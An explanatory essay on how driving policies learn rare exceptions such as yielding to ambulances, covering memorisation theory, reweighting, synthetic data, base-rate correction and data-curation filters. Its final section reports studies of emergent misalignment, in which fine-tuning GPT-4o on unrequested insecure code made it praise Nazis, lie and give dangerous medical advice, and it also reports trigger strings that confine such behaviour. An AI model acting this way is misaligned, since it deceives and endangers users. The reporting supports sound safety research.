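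Asking a model to explain itself doesn't necessarily help. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, on videos of accidents. Some of the models had to reason about how the accident could have been avoided before choosing to stop, slow down or keep their speed. This mostly made them more cautious. In one model, the reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 21.7% to 45.7% in scenes that called for a stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% in scenes that called for keeping speed. When Oh and Lee hid objects in the videos, the models changed their decisions about as often for irrelevant objects as for those that caused the accident.

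### Learning from a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studies what a learner should do with a kind of case it has seen only once. The answer depends on an exact meaning of memorisation. For a training set *S* and its example *i*, with input *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, the degree of memorisation is

P(correct on *xᵢ* after training on *S*) − P(correct on *xᵢ* after training on *S* without example *i*).

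If a policy is trained on an encounter with one unusual fire engine, it might yield with probability 0.95, compared with 0.05 if it is trained without that encounter. The degree of memorisation is the difference, 0.90. The policy's other training examples did not teach it to yield in this case.

In Feldman's model, the data come from many subpopulations of unknown frequency. In driving, these might include a fire engine at night, an unmarked police car with a light behind its windscreen, and an ambulance coming the wrong way up a street. If there are many rare subpopulations, a training set of *n* examples will contain some of them exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/*n* and will come up again, while others are so rare that they hardly matter. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to fit both to get the first kind right.

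Feldman also calculates the price of not doing so. The learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that it fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency, and α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to its chance of appearing exactly once in *n* examples. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

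In one numerical example, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error, where *n* is the number of training examples. Fitting none of them adds about 7 percentage points. On a task with ten classes, the best possible learner would have an error of about 15%.

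Methods that suppress memorisation therefore hurt rare cases first. Regularisation penalises complicated rules, compression shrinks the model, and differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the result. Common cases survive all three because many examples support them. Feldman cites image classifiers whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers when researchers trained them with differential privacy. These figures cover all images, but the theory predicts that the loss falls mainly on unusual ones.

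The argument doesn't apply to the merged observation of the last section. Feldman notes that memorising an odd label can do harm when the learner has many other examples of the same subpopulation. An ambulance that the car can recognise forms a subpopulation of its own, so its label is worth memorising even if the ambulance appears only once.

A learner that memorises rare examples also memorises mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a review of the subject, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look alike by this measure, so filters that discard unusual data may discard useful examples too. The theory also covers classification, where examples are independent, and gives little guidance on a car whose actions change what it sees next. A memorised encounter helps only if the policy treats the next one as similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*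 (2025) suggests that learners can also benefit by combining rare things they have memorised. A car that had met an ambulance in sunshine and a fire engine in snow might then cope with an ambulance in snow.

### Giving rare frames more weight

Engineers can make rare frames count for more by repeating them (oversampling) or by multiplying their loss (reweighting). On average, the two have the same effect on the training objective. If ambulance frames make up one frame in 10,000, each must count 9,999 times to give them half of the total weight. Neither method adds new ambulance encounters, so if the log has 18, the policy trains repeatedly on the same 18, along with whatever else they happen to have in common.

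Sudhakar and colleagues tested a milder version on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and route information and produces a driving path. Their method finds rare frames by looking at what the human driver did next. A frame gets extra weight if the driver then braked harder than 3 m/s², decelerated at more than 1.5 m/s² for half a second, or slowed by more than 30%. Similar tests pick out starting from rest and hard acceleration. They cap the extra weight at 15 times the normal weight and rescale all weights to average 1, because larger weights would otherwise act like a higher learning rate. At the maximum weight, hard-braking frames would rise from 1.5% of the total weight to about 19%, while ambulance frames would rise from 0.01% to only 0.15%.

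Weighting gives important frames more influence in training but adds no information about why the driver braked. Sudhakar and colleagues therefore also trained the model to report the colour of the relevant traffic light and the position of the nearest stop line, using labels from the car's existing perception software. With both changes, the planned path ran over a stop line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, down from 7.3%, and the error in speed at the line fell from 0.816 to 0.712 m/s. But the model also planned needless stops at green lights in 3.9% of cases, up from 3.2%.

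It is unclear how much of this came from the weighting. Reporting the lights and lines without the weighting gave the same 6.8% at red lights and slightly more needless stops (4.0%). The researchers did not measure these errors with the weighting alone. They give no margins of error, and they tested the model only on recordings, so its plans never affected what happened next. The average error in the planned path fell by about 10% both at traffic lights and elsewhere, which suggests a general improvement more than a special gain on rare rules. The researchers also point out that their method can't produce a behaviour that the logs don't contain.

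### Adding real and synthetic rare scenes

The alternative is to find or make more examples. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with real videos of rare events, many filmed with only a front camera. Driving models usually take input from several cameras, so the researchers used a video generator to fill in the missing side and rear views. They then trained an existing driving model, Alpamayo R1, on the completed videos and tested it on 53 rare events in a simulator, where its actions affected what happened next. The table gives its driving scores, where higher is better.

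| Training data added to the base model | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
| Random clips and rare scenes with real views | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 |
| Random clips and rare scenes with generated views | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
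| The same, plus Waymo scenes with generated views | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 |

Most of the improvement came from the random clips, which raised the average from 0.534 to 0.716. The rare scenes helped clearly at complex intersections, where the collision rate also fell from 25% to zero. They made almost no difference for work zones. For cyclists and uncommon vehicles, real views brought small gains, but generated views led to slightly lower scores than the random clips alone. After training, the collision rates at intersections differ by multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests only about eight test cases. Small differences in the table may therefore be noise.

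Adding scenes from Waymo's public dataset improved the model's performance in three categories but worsened it at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues traced the decline to differences in what the "complex intersection" label covers in each dataset. Their first source had 671 examples of intersections where cones or closures overrode the lane markings, and 62 where a police officer or a worker directed traffic. The Waymo data had 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Adding more ordinary intersections did not prepare the model for the unusual ones, and may have taught it to follow the lane markings again.

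An engineer who adds "emergency vehicle" scenes could make the same mistake if most of them show parked ambulances. If the front camera never recorded an ambulance coming up from behind, the generator also has no evidence of it and will most likely fill the generated rear view with ordinary traffic. The training data then shows the driver pulling over for no visible reason.

Simulators can also produce rare events on purpose. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that controls other traffic. In the ideal version, the adversary chooses a traffic pattern *y* with probability

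P(*y*) ∝ P₀(*y*) × exp(−*J*(*y*)/τ),

where P₀ is how likely the pattern is in normal traffic, *J* is the total reward the policy would earn in it, and τ sets how strongly the adversary favours failures. Suppose a dangerous cut-in makes up 1% of normal traffic and lowers the reward by 5τ. Its weight rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it then makes up 60% of the training.

The adversary keeps learning too, because a fixed set of hard cases becomes less useful as the policy improves. The paper warns that an overly aggressive adversary can overwhelm the policy and destabilise training. One that searches only for collisions will miss other failures, such as leaving the road. An adversary can expose only the mistakes that the reward penalises, so if the simulator has no penalty for blocking an ambulance, the adversary gets no reward for sending one.

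### Correcting for the altered base rate

All these methods make the exception look more common than it is. A model that estimates the chance of an exception after training on such data will overestimate it on the road. If the engineer knows both base rates, a simple formula corrects this:

true odds = model odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds).

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose an exception has a real base rate of 0.1%, the engineer oversampled it to 50% of the training data, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 in some situation. The model odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The real base-rate odds are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001, and the training odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1. Multiplying the model odds by the real base-rate odds and dividing by the training odds gives true odds of about 0.009, which is a probability of about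 0.9%.

In the balanced training data, a score of 0.9 means that the model's evidence is nine times as common in exceptions as in ordinary situations. Suppose this evidence is a red flicker in a mirror that appears in 90% of exceptions and 10% of ordinary situations. Among a million real situations, 1,000 are exceptions. The flicker appears in 900 of these and in 99,900 of the 999,000 ordinary situations, so only 900 of the 100,800 situations with a flicker, or about 0.9%, are exceptions.

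This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the base-rate odds by the strength of the evidence. Oversampling changes only the base rate, so strong evidence can still give high odds after the base rate is corrected. If a siren and flashing lights together are a million times as common in exceptions as elsewhere, the true odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of an exception, even with a real base rate of 0.1%.

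Even at a probability of 0.9%, the car should sometimes yield. If *B* is the penalty for blocking an ambulance and *N* is the penalty for a needless stop, as in the last section, the car should yield when *B* is more than 111 times *N*. Without the correction, it would yield whenever *B* was more than a ninth of *N*, and it would stop for many flickers.

The formula requires the model's probabilities to be accurate for the data it trained on, which is often not true of neural networks. The added exceptions must also resemble real ones. If every simulated ambulance has the same unnaturally clean paint, the model learns how strongly clean paint indicates an ambulance, and changing the base rate won't correct that. The real base rate may also be uncertain or vary from place to place. If it is 1% near a hospital, the same score of 0.9 means a probability of 8.3%.

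Reweighting requires the same correction, since counting an exception *w* times multiplies its training odds by *w*. But many driving policies output a path without a probability, so the correction can't be applied to them. An engineer could instead finish training on data in their natural proportions, though the rare frames would then again contribute only a tiny share of the loss.

### Emergency vehicles in tests and on the road

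Recent tests suggest that emergency vehicles remain difficult to handle even when the input shows them. Zhu and colleagues simulated seven kinds of encounter, such as an ambulance passing between two queues or crossing a junction against a red light. They tested seven learned models that predict where vehicles will go over the next five seconds. The best model had an average error of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for simply assuming that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction. None of the models had trained on these simulations, so unfamiliar roads and data formats may explain part of the gap.

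They also asked five vision-language models to label 105 videos as normal, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate model got 70.48% right but identified none of the near misses or collisions. Its scores imply that it called every video normal, much like the policy that always drives on. The benchmark doesn't show whether a driverless car would yield, because the sensors are on the emergency vehicle and no tested model controls a car.

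A learner that recognises an ambulance may have to break another rule to yield to it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules in five countries. In the hardest questions, one rule requires an action that another forbids. The researchers resolve these conflicts with a fixed order of priority that starts with pedestrian safety, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from people directing traffic, and traffic lights.

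The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.91% of the single-rule questions correctly but only 44.19% of those with a conflict. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A group of 30 human drivers scored above 98% on a sample from every level. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score on conflicts only to 47.42%, so difficulty reading the images was not the main problem. Training on similar questions helped more. A combination of training, access to the rule books and step-by-step reasoning raised one smaller model's score from 35.0% to 60.2%.

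These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The order of priority is also debatable, because the researchers base it on Chinese traffic law but apply it to all five countries. A model that answers the questions correctly may still drive badly.

NHTSA no longer accepts rarity as an excuse when driverless cars interfere with first responders. In a letter of 8 July 2026, it writes that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It calls the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency" and asks developers to put their resources into fixing it immediately.

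An event can be rare per mile but common for a fleet, so the regulator and the engineer with a log full of ordinary frames can both be right. In the earlier example, a car encounters an ambulance once in 56 hours of driving, which is about once every 1,400 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would have about 720 encounters a week. If its cars handled 99% of them correctly, they would still get in an ambulance's way about seven times a week.

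A fleet of that size could also collect more than 37,000 encounters a year, so a large operator is less likely than a university laboratory to be short of examples. But the recordings show what the driverless car did, which may have been wrong, so someone has to work out the right action before an encounter can serve as a demonstration.

NHTSA didn't explain in its letter why the cars failed, and public records seldom show whether training data were responsible. A car that blocks an ambulance may have missed the siren, recognised the ambulance but predicted its path badly, been trained on too few similar examples, or stopped because of a fallback rule that engineers wrote by hand. The causes of incidents with school buses are similarly uncertain. An investigator would need the sensor recordings, the car's internal estimates at the time and a count of similar cases in the training data to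 identify the cause. Ideally, the developer would also retrain the policy with more such cases and replay the encounter.

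## Telling a real exception from a demonstrator's mistake

Recordings of human drivers also need checking. If they contain only one case of a driver pulling over beside a large white vehicle, the driver may have been responding to a siren or may have made a mistake, and the log can look the same either way.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a pull-over was a response to a real ambulance is

P(ambulance | pulled over) = *py* / (*py* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

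Here *p* is the share of large white vehicles that are ambulances on a call, *y* is the share of drivers who yield to them, and *e* is the share who pull over by mistake beside other large white vehicles. Suppose *y* is 80% and *e* is 0.5%. If *p* is 1%, a pull-over has a 62% chance of being correct. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is 14%. An engineer who has only the log knows how often drivers pulled over but doesn't know *p*, *y* or *e*.

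When several people label the same photographs or documents, engineers can estimate each person's error rate from their disagreements, for instance with the Dawid-Skene algorithm. But a driving log usually contains only one driver's response to each encounter.

### How often people break the rule

Drivers also make the opposite mistake and carry on when they should yield. Apiratwarakul, Artpru and colleagues (2018), in *The Study of Driving Behavior When Encounter the Light and Siren*, recorded how traffic in Thailand responded to ambulances on emergency calls. Of 299 cars, 40.8% moved completely out of the ambulance's lane, 40.1% moved partly out of it and 19.1% did not move aside. If an engineer counts a partial move as yielding, 81% of the drivers yielded, but if only clearing the lane counts, 59% failed to yield. A policy that copies the most common action would therefore yield under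 the first labelling scheme and block the ambulance under the second.

The error rate also varied with the time of day. Across all vehicle types, 18% failed to move aside during the day shift, but only 5% between midnight and 8 a.m. Lighter traffic at night may explain some of the difference, since a driver in a jam may have nowhere to go.

Elsewhere, the figures range widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Effectiveness of media awareness campaigns on the proportion of vehicles* (Shaikh, Baig and Polkowski, 2017) found that at least one vehicle failed to give space in 122 of 245 observations of ambulances in traffic. One uncooperative driver in a long queue was enough for an observation to be included in the 122, and about a fifth of the ambulances had no siren on. *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During “Blue-light” Driving*, a video study of German ambulances,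 reports obstruction in only 2.1% of 1,177 situations involving right of way. But in 77.4% of those situations the ambulance had a clear lane or no vehicles ahead of it at the junction, which meant few drivers had to do anything.

In the United States, drivers must slow down or change lanes when they pass certain vehicles stopped at the roadside. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) used traffic cameras to watch 12,365 drivers pass 169 incident scenes in 13 states. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study shows 1 in 3 drivers ignore roadside safety laws*, 36% neither slowed down nor changed lanes. Drivers complied 58% of the time when passing a tow truck and 66% of the time when passing a police car.

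Stopped school buses are another exception that people often ignore. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) reports that 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes in one day, or 0.55 per bus. The survey doesn't count the motorists who stopped, so we can't calculate from it what share broke the law. The share would be about 1% if 50 motorists a day met each bus while it was stopped, and 11% if five did.

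Many data-cleaning methods treat unusual actions as errors. When 36% of drivers pass an incident scene without slowing down or moving over, these methods will leave that behaviour in the training data because it isn't unusual.

### Dropping the least typical 2%

A filter can raise average accuracy and still remove every exception. For example, suppose a log has 10,000 records of a car beside a large vehicle. In 50 of them, the vehicle is an ambulance with visible flashing lights, and the driver correctly pulls over. In the other 9,950, the right action is to drive on, but 150 drivers pull over by mistake.

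A policy that learns these frequencies and draws its actions from them always yields to the ambulances. For the other vehicles, it pulls over needlessly 1.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 98.5%. An engineer then deletes the 2% of records with the least typical actions, which are the 200 pull-overs. The retrained policy always drives on. Its accuracy rises to 99.5%, but it no longer yields to any ambulances. If the engineer cleans the test data in the same way, the measured accuracy is 100%.

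Deletion replaces 150 needless stops with 50 blocked ambulances, so it is worthwhile only if blocking an ambulance is less than three times as bad as a needless stop. The gain in accuracy also depends on the policy drawing its actions at random. A policy that always took the most likely action would get every case right without any deletion, because it can see the flashing lights and would ignore the 150 mistakes.

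If the car can't see the lights, deleting the 50 correct pull-overs barely worsens its driving, but the engineer should keep them for the model that predicts the policy's mistakes.

### Scoring demonstrations by how predictable they are

Real filters are more careful than this, but some share the same weakness. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score robot demonstrations using the mutual information between situations *S* and actions *A*:

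*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*).

*H*(*A*) measures how varied the actions are overall, and *H*(*A* | *S*) measures how unpredictable they remain once the situation is known. A dataset scores highly if it contains many different actions, each easy to predict from the situation.

The method first compresses the situations and actions into short lists of numbers, so that it can measure how similar they are. For each recorded step, it finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest record, where a near record must have both a similar situation and a similar action. It then counts the situations, *n*ₛ, and the actions, *n*ₐ, that lie within this distance. The step's score, up to constants, is

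−ψ(*n*ₛ + 1) − ψ(*n*ₐ + 1),

where ψ is a function close to the natural logarithm. The method averages the scores over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

In the original log, 100 drivers continued and one pulled over. An ordinary record has many close neighbours, so its distance might take in only 20 situations and 20 actions, for a score of about −6.0. The lone pull-over has no similar record nearby, so its distance must extend to the ordinary records. It then takes in about 100 situations and 100 actions, and the score falls to −9.2. Several matching pull-overs would be neighbours of one another, so the penalty would be smaller.

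Whether the filter removes the pull-over also depends on how the engineer divides the recordings. In a 20-second clip, the pull-over accounts for much of the average score, but in an hour's drive it hardly changes the average. Hejna and colleagues scored whole demonstrations because a filter that judged each step separately might remove essential steps that are hard to predict, such as closing a robot's gripper at exactly the right moment.

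Hejna and colleagues also consider demonstrators who know something the robot doesn't, such as where an object hidden from its cameras is. Their actions are harder to predict from the robot's observations, so the method tends to remove these demonstrations, which Hejna and colleagues consider an advantage. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) offers some support for this view. In a task that assigned patients to physicians, policies trained on an expert with full information did worse than those trained on an expert that planned for several possible futures. But if a car has no microphone, the method would also tend to remove demonstrations in which the driver pulls over on hearing a siren.

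The filter helped in several robot tasks. When a simulated robot had to move a can between bins, training on the filtered demonstrations raised success by more than 10% over training on all of them. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, the policy trained on all the demonstrations did slightly better than the one trained on the half that the filter kept. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds. It can favour long pauses because they are easy to predict, so a driver who sits in front of an ambulance without moving could score very well.

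### Letting the best-scoring expert overrule the others

Engineers can look for the best action instead of the most typical one. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for simulated racing cars that learn from several imperfect experts. The learner drives while the experts take turns watching it, and the expert on watch takes over when the learner gets into trouble. The system records what the expert sees and does while intervening.

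The system then uses a safety score based on the distance to obstacles to pick out bad demonstrations. When the score turns negative, it ends the run and deletes the preceding 70 steps, because the error probably began before the danger appeared. Next, it looks for conflicts by treating laser scans with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as the same situation. It rates each action in the group by adding a safety score and a speed score, each scaled from 0 to 1, and replaces all the actions in the group with the best one.

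The five experts in the main experiment steered the wrong way with probability 0.5 when they tried to change lanes. They collided in 34.8% of races on average, while the trained policy collided in 21.2%. The policy overtook its opponent in 78.1% of races, compared with 64.9% for the experts. The experts tended to crash at different places on the track, so the learner could copy each expert where that expert drove well. The benefit peaked after about 300 training runs and then declined, perhaps because more bad demonstrations got through.

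The method would give the ambulance example the wrong action. A laser scan measures distances, so an ambulance and a van of the same size look nearly identical and end up in one group. Suppose driving on scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for speed, and pulling over scores 1.0 and 0.1. Driving on has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.1, so the method keeps the record of the single pull-over in the dataset but changes its action to "drive on".

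Adding a point for making way would raise the score for pulling over to 2.1. Pulling over would then overwrite the 100 correct decisions to drive on, because the method allows only one action per group. To handle the exception, the engineer needs both a score that rewards yielding and a similarity measure that separates ambulances from vans. Sun and colleagues found that the similarity threshold matters even in racing. A threshold of 1 turns off the comparison, and a threshold that is too low merges situations that need different actions.

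### Estimating each driver's skill

An odd action may deserve more trust if a skilled driver took it. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate demonstrators' skill from recordings whose actions aren't labeled as good or bad. They assume that everyone's records come from the same two policies, one ideal and one worse, and that people differ only in α, the share that comes from the ideal policy.

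The algorithm starts with a random guess of each demonstrator's skill. It trains a model to predict which demonstrator produced each pairing of situation and action, then uses the guessed skills to convert that prediction into the probability that the pairing is good. It re-estimates each demonstrator's skill as the share of their pairings with a probability above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimated skills are all almost equal, it starts again. An expert checks a few pairings, because the algorithm can otherwise confuse good with bad.

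With two drivers who contribute equally and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1, the conversion is

P(the skilled driver made this record) = 0.8*x* + 0.1,

where *x* is the probability that the action is good. If the model is 90% sure that a pull-over came from the skilled driver, *x* is 1 and the method keeps it. If it is 90% sure that the pull-over came from the other driver, *x* is 0 and the method rejects it. Rarity doesn't count against the action, although a model may not learn much from one record. If both drivers pull over equally often, *x* is 0.5, which isn't enough to count as good.

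The conversion can also go wrong when the observation doesn't distinguish an ambulance from other large white vehicles. Suppose each driver passes 1,000 large white vehicles, ten of them ambulances, and neither makes a needless stop. The skilled driver yields to nine ambulances and the other driver to three. Since 75% of the pull-overs come from the skilled driver, *x* is 0.81 for pulling over. The skilled driver made slightly less than half of the decisions to drive on, so *x* is just under 0.5 for driving on. Pan and colleagues later train a policy with −log(1 − *x*) as its reward. Here the reward would be 1.67 for pulling over and 0.69 for driving on, beside every large white vehicle.

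The experiments used simulated robots and six demonstrators with 5,000 records each. When the demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the method classified more than 99.9% of the records correctly in all four tasks. In a walking task, the resulting policy earned a reward of 3,959, while the best competing method without access to the correct labels earned 1,187. When all the skills were between 0.05 and 0.15, only 43% to 79% of the records the method initially marked as good were actually good. Further training alongside the policy raised that share to at least 88%.

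The researchers created the data by mixing records from a good and a poor version of the same policy. Real drivers' mistakes are more systematic, and someone who drives well on ordinary roads may still handle ambulances badly. The method gives each record its own score but describes each person's skill with one number. An earlier method, ILEED, estimates each person's skill in each situation, which seems better suited to this problem. But as Pan and colleagues point out, it treats mistakes as random choices among the available actions. A driver who fails to yield usually keeps going, and ILEED may mistake that habit for skill.

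Estimating a driver's skill in each situation also requires enough encounters with that situation. If a driver meets an ambulance once in 56 hours, as in the earlier example, a year of commuting may include fewer than ten encounters. Engineers could pool similar drivers or similar kinds of emergency, but the estimates would then be less informative about any one driver or situation.

### Judging demonstrations by the policy's results

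Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge each demonstration by whether it helps the trained policy succeed. They train a policy on all the data, run it, and mark each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1). Then they calculate how much giving a demonstration slightly more weight in training would raise the probability of the actions the policy took. In simplified form, the demonstration's score is

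average over runs of (outcome × effect on the actions in that run).

A demonstration's score rises if it makes the policy more likely to take the actions in successful runs, and falls if it does the same for the actions in failed runs. The engineer removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains the policy. A mathematical approximation called an influence function estimates each demonstration's effect on the policy without retraining it once for every demonstration.

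In one of their tests, a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by lifting it and putting it down first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin. The robot couldn't see this change, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, it lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Agia and colleagues also tested Hejna and colleagues' filter, which wrongly rated the more varied lifting demonstrations as poor, so the policy kept sliding the bin.

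CUPID's recovery of a minority behaviour that a predictability filter had undervalued is encouraging for exceptions. However, lifting made up a third of the demonstrations, and the robot could safely lift the bin every time, so it didn't have to work out when to lift. Pulling over beside every white vehicle would be unsafe, so a driving policy would have to learn when to do it. A single correct pull-over is also much weaker evidence than dozens of demonstrations.

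CUPID's score for the pull-over depends on the test drives. If none of them includes an ambulance, driving on always succeeds, so CUPID marks the pull-over as harmful. If some do, and blocking an ambulance counts as a failure, the pull-over can gain points. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. If 1% of drives included an ambulance, 25 drives would have a 22% chance of including at least one and 100 drives a 63% chance, so an engineer would have to stage the encounters.

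Staging them helps most if the car can tell an ambulance from a van. If it can't, both kinds of drive affect the same prediction, and 99 successful drives outweigh one failure.

Agia and colleagues also found that removing data doesn't always help. In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse.

### Reviewing what a filter discards

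A person can check the records that a filter marks for deletion. In the example with 10,000 records, the filter marks 200. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about three hours and twenty minutes, compared with about 167 hours for the full log. Restoring the 50 records of real ambulances and deleting the 150 mistakes would leave a log with no errors.

The reviewer needs more information than the filter had. Someone who sees only the front camera's image of a white vehicle can't tell whether the driver heard a siren. Sound, a rear view, a few more seconds of video or asking the driver soon afterwards might settle it. If not, the engineer can leave the record out of the policy's training data but keep it as a possible sign of a blind spot.

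Reviewing discarded records won't find the drivers who failed to yield, because their actions look normal and pass the filter. An engineer can instead search for the cue, collecting every recording that contains a siren or flashing lights and checking what the driver did. At the rate assumed earlier, a thousand hours of driving contain about 18 encounters with ambulances, so a person could review all of them in an afternoon. But the search relies on a detector to recognise the cue, so it will miss any encounters the detector misses, such as those with unmarked police cars.

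## When exceptions change behaviour in ordinary cases

A self-driving car that learns to yield to ambulances can also start pulling over when it has no reason to. We should expect a few of these mistakes if its sensors can't tell an ambulance from a white van. But they can also happen when the input clearly shows whether a siren is on, because a broad rule for when to pull over often fits the training examples as well as the narrow one.

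Suppose an engineer takes a policy that drives well and trains it further on nothing but ambulance encounters, in which the driver always pulls over. "Pull over when there is a siren" fits these examples perfectly, and so does "pull over". A very small model shows how training divides the change between the two. Let the policy's log-odds of pulling over be

*b* + *ws*,

where *s* is 1 if there is a siren and 0 if not, *b* is the general tendency to pull over and *w* is the effect of the siren. At the start, *w* is 0 and the policy pulls over 0.1% of the time, which is a log-odds of −6.9. To pull over for 95% of sirens, it needs a log-odds of 2.9, a rise of about 9.9. Since *s* is 1 in every example, gradient descent raises *b* and *w* equally, by about 4.9 each. Without a siren, the log-odds are now −2.0, so the car pulls over 12% of the time on an ordinary road.

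The result is worse if the siren registers only faintly. If *s* is 0.1 during an encounter, almost all of the change goes into *b*, and the car pulls over about 95% of the time with or without a siren.

Ordinary driving in the training data prevents this, because each ordinary frame lowers *b* again without changing *w*. Luo and colleagues built control scenes without a pedestrian for the same purpose.

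Real policies have millions of parameters, and it's hard to change one fact about a recorded drive while keeping the rest. Such a change is easy with language models, because a researcher can rewrite the request in every training example and leave the response untouched.

### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues,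 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, and that the share was 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One was trained on the same requests answered with secure code and stayed well behaved, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class, and it also seemed fine. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference in behaviour must have come from the requests. The researchers' explanation was that a flaw nobody asked for suggests a malicious assistant, while a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for it.

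A meaningless marker can also confine the behaviour to prompts that contain it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 insecure examples with an unusual string of characters in the prompt and 6,000 secure examples without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise.

Those secure examples gave the model a contrast to learn from. Saxena (2026) removed that contrast in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*. Three open models trained only on harmful advice, and every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. After training on medical advice, the models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompt included that instruction, but at most 1.0% of the time without it. The small driving model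 above would have spread the behaviour much more. After training on financial advice, however, the rate without the instruction was 6.25% to 16.25%. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that they are hard to isolate. The financial rates are all multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests about 80 answers per test, so small differences may be noise.

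Later results made the control with the legitimate requests less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and added similar wording about preparing materials for a class to the test questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while the rate for a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate with the same wording was only 0.3%.

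Marking the circumstance therefore limits where the behaviour appears, but the behaviour can still be broad when the mark is present. The answers in the 7.1% were about topics such as gender roles, not code. A comparable car would drive normally in ordinary traffic but pull over beside a tow truck because the truck's lights are flashing.

### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the top 1,000 to see which affected the model's behaviour.

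The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their explanation, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. By this account, fine-tuning that rewards insecure code amplifies a villain because this makes such code more likely, but it also makes the villain's other habits more likely. The persona corresponds to *b* in the driving example.

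Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) isolated the persona before any harmful fine-tuning, which is evidence that the persona is a cause and not just a by-product.

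Training can change a model more narrowly, but it doesn't by default. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model learned the bad behaviour without becoming generally misaligned. It also cites a comparison of several defences, none of which achieved this perfectly.

### How many bad examples it takes

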